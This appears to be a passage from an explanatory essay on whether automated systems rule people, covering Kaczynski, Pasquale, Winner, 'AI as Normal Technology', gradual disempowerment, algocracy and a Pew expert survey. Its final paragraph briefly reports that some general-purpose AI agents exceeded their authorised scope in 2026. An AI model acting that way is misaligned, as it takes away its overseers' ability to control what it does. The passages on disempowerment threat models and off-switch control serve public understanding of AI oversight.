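An early reply to Joy in MIT Technology Review was that machines would not become more intelligent just because they became faster. That is much less reassuring now. But Kaczynski's argument starts from machines that outperform people at everything, and a lane-keeping system or an index fund is nothing like that.

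A more serious problem is Kaczynski's inference that if people could not turn off all the machines, they would have to accept all the machines' decisions. A city cannot do without its water supply, but it can still change the price, replace a pump or dismiss the manager. Switching everything off is the most drastic form of control and the one people need least often. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people have also lost the ability to judge and correct individual decisions. He assumes they have, but this needs separate evidence.

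Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows another answer from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Someone who believes in drift could reply that each person has sensible reasons for adopting a technology, but that everyone may later be unable to go back. For example, shops may stop selling paper maps because drivers use route apps, even though no driver chose that outcome.

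### Rule by the owners

Kaczynski also described a future in which people keep control of the machines, but a tiny elite controls all the large systems. Many people who reject the rest of his thinking believe a milder version of this about the present.

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that power belongs to the firms that design and use algorithms to rate people's creditworthiness and reputation, rank search results and run financial markets. These firms know a great deal about the public, while trade secret law helps them hide their own methods. In his account, governments can therefore respond with disclosure rules, audits and limits on what the firms may do.

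The forecaster Paul Saffo took a similar view in an essay for Pew Research Center's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), a collection of expert opinions. He wrote that AI systems, however brilliant, will always work for someone other than the user. His example was a ride-hailing company such as Uber, whose software could in theory serve passengers and drivers. In his account, it calculates how far fares can rise before passengers leave and how little drivers can earn before they refuse to drive. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University told Pew Research Center that society would be asking which humans are in control and whether they understand the consequences of their systems, rather than whether humans are in control at all.

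This fits much of what happens with cars, portfolios and search, where companies have made choices their customers did not know about. It fits less well when the owners do not get what they want either. The mutual fund company that sold heavily in the 2010 crash owned its program and did not want prices to collapse.

The political theorist Langdon Winner agreed that technology can serve the powerful, but he did not think its owners fully control it. In "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980), he argued that some technologies require a particular arrangement of authority, whoever owns them. Even a democracy needs a strict chain of command to look after its nuclear weapons.

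In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. If a school buys a machine that marks multiple-choice tests cheaply, teachers may gradually spend more time on what such tests can measure and less on essays, although neither the school nor the machine's maker wanted that. The school could stop using the machine, but having it has changed what the school tries to do.

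Competition also limits owners. A firm that must automate to survive may have very little power over whether its industry automates, even if it has a lot of power over its customers. Saffo could fairly reply that the owners still take most of the profit, but they can profit from a change without directing it. A law aimed at the owners' intentions will miss harm that none of them intended.

### Tools under ordinary control

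In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important. As a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, explains, they compare it with electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal.

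Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions have time to adapt to AI. A company can release a new model in a day, but a hospital or a bank may need years to reorganise its work around it, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also separate a system's abilities from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do. A program that predicts share prices perfectly cannot trade unless someone gives it access to an account. They recommend familiar methods of control, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can reach, and expect more human work to consist of supervising AI.

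Robert Atkinson, the president of a technology policy institute, was even more confident in his answer to Pew Research Center. He reasoned that automated decisions would have to be better on average than human ones and improve people's lives, because otherwise nobody would use the systems and companies could not sell them. He also thought people would usually be able to override the decisions.

Atkinson's reasoning assumes that a system's harms fall on the people who buy it. But in San Francisco, people in an ambulance were stuck behind a driverless taxi they had not hired. His point about overriding is also weaker than it looks, because a driver who is allowed to brake may not be watching the road.

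Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have mostly objected to the word "normal". *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI. It is hard to think of an earlier tool that took over such decisions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Both criticisms apply more to general-purpose systems than to narrow ones, which already look fairly normal.

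For narrow systems, the weak point is the institutions that oversee them. Ordinary control works only if somebody exercises it, and the rule that should have protected Knight Capital existed before its accident but didn't prevent it. Regulators also tend to learn from failures, so they may act only after the harm is done. Narayanan and Kapoor can partly accept this, because they offer their view as a description, a forecast and advice about how to treat AI. If governments and companies stopped paying for oversight, the description would become false, though the advice would still be good.

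### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over society step by step as machines replace them in its functions, with no sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen in the economy, culture and the state. They think these systems still broadly serve people but could stop doing so without any machine seeking power. They do not claim that machines rule now.

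The paper "Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two ways people keep systems such as governments and companies serving them. One is explicit, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is implicit and comes from the systems' need for people. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even between elections. If it could raise the same money by taxing the profits of automated companies, it would lose much of that reason. The implicit kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

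Kulveit and colleagues give two figures for how much the US economy still depends on people. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. Most people can spend only what they earn, so if machines did most of the work, businesses would have less reason to make what people want, unless people had another source of income.

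Companies would automate because their rivals did, and because copying a program costs far less than training a person. People would also stop preparing for work that machines might soon take over. A student who expects software to replace translators will probably not spend five years learning to translate, so there will be fewer translators even if the software works less well than expected.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing relative influence from becoming unable to meet basic needs. Suppose people control $90 of every $100 that an economy spends. The economy then grows to ten times its size, and people control $200 of every $1,000. They are more than twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 20%, so most of what the economy does is no longer for them. This is relative disempowerment, and it might appear as a boom in ordinary statistics. If machines' demand for land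 and energy has also tripled the price of food and housing, people are worse off in absolute terms, because their $200 buys only as much food and housing as $67 did before.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not be able to stop this process even if they noticed it, because losses in one area weaken their defences in another. For example, voters could demand laws to protect jobs, but companies that had grown rich from automation could spend some of that money on lobbying and on persuading voters. The researchers say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing this, and they think the result could be permanent and even lead to human extinction.

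Kulveit and colleagues' forecast is about AI that can replace people at almost everything. They contrast it with earlier machines that took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move to other work. They mention trading and product recommendation only as a small part of the economy where people have already delegated choices. Narrow systems alone would therefore be unlikely to bring about the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear, though they may be early steps towards it.

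Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, published a detailed critique of such scenarios in August 2026. He credits them with taking politics and culture into account, but thinks they still treat technology as the main force and people as passive. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, forming movements and fighting back. A society that slid towards disaster without serious opposition would be historically unusual.

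This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss resistance and explain why it might fail. But Jedlička is right that the outcome depends on how strong the resistance is. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that automation takes away 3% of people's remaining influence each year. With no opposition, they would have 22% of their original influence after 50 years (0.97⁵⁰) and eventually almost none. Now suppose that opposition wins back 2% of everything lost so far each year. People's influence then settles at 40%, where the yearly loss equals the yearly recovery:

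0.03 × 40 = 0.02 × 60

The result changes if people need influence to resist. A strike, for example, hurts an employer only if he needs the workers. Suppose the recovery is 2% of what people have lost, multiplied by the share of influence they still have. Recovery is then always smaller than the loss. After a century, people have about 16% of their original influence, and it is still falling. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show where the two sides disagree. Jedlička expects resistance to be powerful, while Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken the means of resisting. If both are partly right, early objections matter a great deal.

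Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such AI exists. If his critique is right, a smooth decline is less likely, but some of the alternatives are violent, and he does not claim that conflict would make the future safe.

### Algocracy

Suppose a council uses a learned program to decide who gets housing support. The council owns the program, elected councillors approved it, and they could switch it off tomorrow. Humans are plainly in charge, but something still seems wrong if a family asks why their application failed and no official can tell them.

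The philosopher John Danaher examined this problem in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). The sociologist A. Aneesh had used the word "algocracy" ten years earlier for government by computer code, as distinct from government by bureaucratic rules or market prices. Danaher was concerned with public decisions, which he thought are legitimate only if the people subject to them can to some extent understand them and take part in making them. A system may prevent this because officials keep it secret or because nobody can understand how it reaches decisions. He discussed restricting such systems and finding ways for people to work with them, but was not confident that either would succeed.

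His argument does not depend on machines having power of their own, and it would apply even if every official were honest and the program made better decisions than people did. If officials wrongly rejected 5% of applicants and the program wrongly rejects 2%, most families gain from the change. But a family in the 2% may have no way to find the mistake, whereas an official's written reasons would have given them something to dispute.

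A defender of the program could answer that most voters cannot follow how a central bank sets interest rates either. They accept its decisions because elected politicians gave it a task and outsiders can examine its record. The same arrangement might be enough for an algorithm. This is a good answer for policies that affect everyone alike, since those can be judged by their overall results. It is less convincing for a decision about one family, who want to know whether the program was right about them.

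A decision can also be illegitimate even when people can follow how it was made. In the late 2010s, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to find people it thought it had overpaid in benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, or A$26,000 in total, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The scheme could spread her income evenly over all 26 fortnights. She would then appear to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no earnings, and the government would demand money she did not owe. Any accountant could have spotted the error. The government conceded in 2019 that it could not lawfully raise debts in this way, but by then it had pursued hundreds of thousands of people.

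Danaher's question matters less for a private service that people can easily leave. Nobody has to justify a robo-adviser's method to the public as a council must justify how it treats applicants. Web search is harder to classify, because a private company's ranking can affect what voters learn before an election.

### What counts as ruling

Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly AI will replace workers, but much of it is about what "rule" means, including whether a ruler must have intentions. Narrow AI does not rule anyone on Emerson's account of power, because it makes no demands that people could resist.

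Designers can also escape responsibility when people say that the machine rules. Forster and Kaczynski would probably reply that a person with no say in her own life has lost her freedom whether or not anybody meant to take it. They are right about the loss, but the remedy still depends on whether anybody intended it. People can bargain with a company or vote out a government, whereas a harmful process that nobody intends has to be redesigned.

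A second dispute is whether an off switch counts as control if it costs too much to use. Suppose a city would lose $10 million for each day its automated traffic system was off. If the system began to cause $2 million of damage a day, officials would leave it running, although they would be free to stop it. If a backup cut the cost of stopping to $1 million a day, they would switch it off. People will therefore tolerate harm roughly up to the cost of stopping the system. This makes control through an off switch a matter of degree, although Butler and Kaczynski treated it as all or nothing.

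Shutting down an automated system may also affect different people in different cases. When California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, the company had to stop its driverless service there, but its passengers could still take ordinary taxis, so the state could use its power with little disruption to the public. A regulator would find it much harder to close the stock exchanges for a month, because that would disrupt many more people.

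The remaining dispute is about outcomes that nobody chose, which markets and bureaucracies have produced for centuries. In his essay for Pew Research Center, the futurist Jamais Cascio mentions the view that corporate rules and countless small choices already work like autonomous systems and lack only "a digital face".

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody" and warned that it could be among the most tyrannical kinds of rule. A person sent from office to office by officials who cannot change the rules still has to obey. The economist Friedrich Hayek, by contrast, held in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that impersonal forces do not coerce, because coercion means being made to serve another person's will. A climber trapped in a crevasse is not being coerced, even though he has no way out. By that standard, a saver who loses money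 in a crash caused by many programs is unlucky but not ruled by them.

Arendt and Hayek described different situations, and computers are involved in both. A benefits program issues decisions that people must obey, with penalties if they refuse and perhaps nobody to appeal to. It makes sense to call that "rule by nobody". A falling share price harms people without ordering them to do anything, so "rule" seems the wrong word even when the harm is greater.

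### The five cases compared

The table applies the four questions about control to the five uses of automation in driving, investing and search.

| Case | Who sets the aim? | Who makes each decision? | Who can override it in time? | Who can end or replace it at a bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation | Driver chooses the trip, maker the method | Software, while switched on | Driver, if watching | Driver, easily |
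| Driverless taxi | Passenger chooses the destination, company the rest | Software, sometimes with remote staff | In an emergency, only software | Passenger, company or state |
| Automated trading | Each firm for its program, nobody for the market | Programs | Mostly limits set in advance | One firm, at some cost; the whole market, hardly |
| Automated portfolio | Saver broadly, provider in detail | Fund's rule or adviser's software | Saver, if she notices | Saver, fairly easily; large institutions, with difficulty |
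| Web search | User chooses the query, company the ranking | Software ranks, user chooses a link | User, if she suspects an error | User, easily; society, with difficulty |

In each case, software makes most of the individual decisions, which is why the idea of machine rule is appealing, but the software does not choose its own aim. Companies set most of the detailed aims, as Pasquale would expect. The main exception is the market as a whole, which has no owner.

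The answers about overriding give Wiener some support, since people are often too slow or do not know that anything is wrong.

In the last column, individuals are generally in a better position than society. A user can leave Google in a minute, but a country would need much longer to build another full index of the web. If gradual disempowerment were under way in these fields, one sign would be a growing number of systems that any one person could give up but society as a whole could not.

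### What experts expect

In a survey conducted from 29 June to 8 August 2022 and published in 2023, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts whether, by 2035, AI systems would be designed so that people could easily control most of the technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of 540 respondents, 56% said no and 44% said yes.

These figures represent only the opinions of the people who responded. The organisers e-mailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, who could pass the invitation on, and counted everyone who chose to reply. People with strong views may have been more likely to take part. The published account also describes those who said yes as hoping or expecting that people would have control, so the 44% may include wishes as well as forecasts.

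Respondents who answered no were not necessarily predicting rule by machines. The question covered only whether ordinary people would easily be in control, and several respondents thought companies and governments would keep control for themselves. The canvass also closed before ChatGPT was released, so the answers are weak evidence of what the same people would think now.

Some general-purpose agents exceeded their authorised scope in 2026. This is a different worry from dependence on narrow systems, because such an agent can escape control even if nobody depends on it. With a narrow system, the worry is that it can become too hard to give up, even if it stays within its task.
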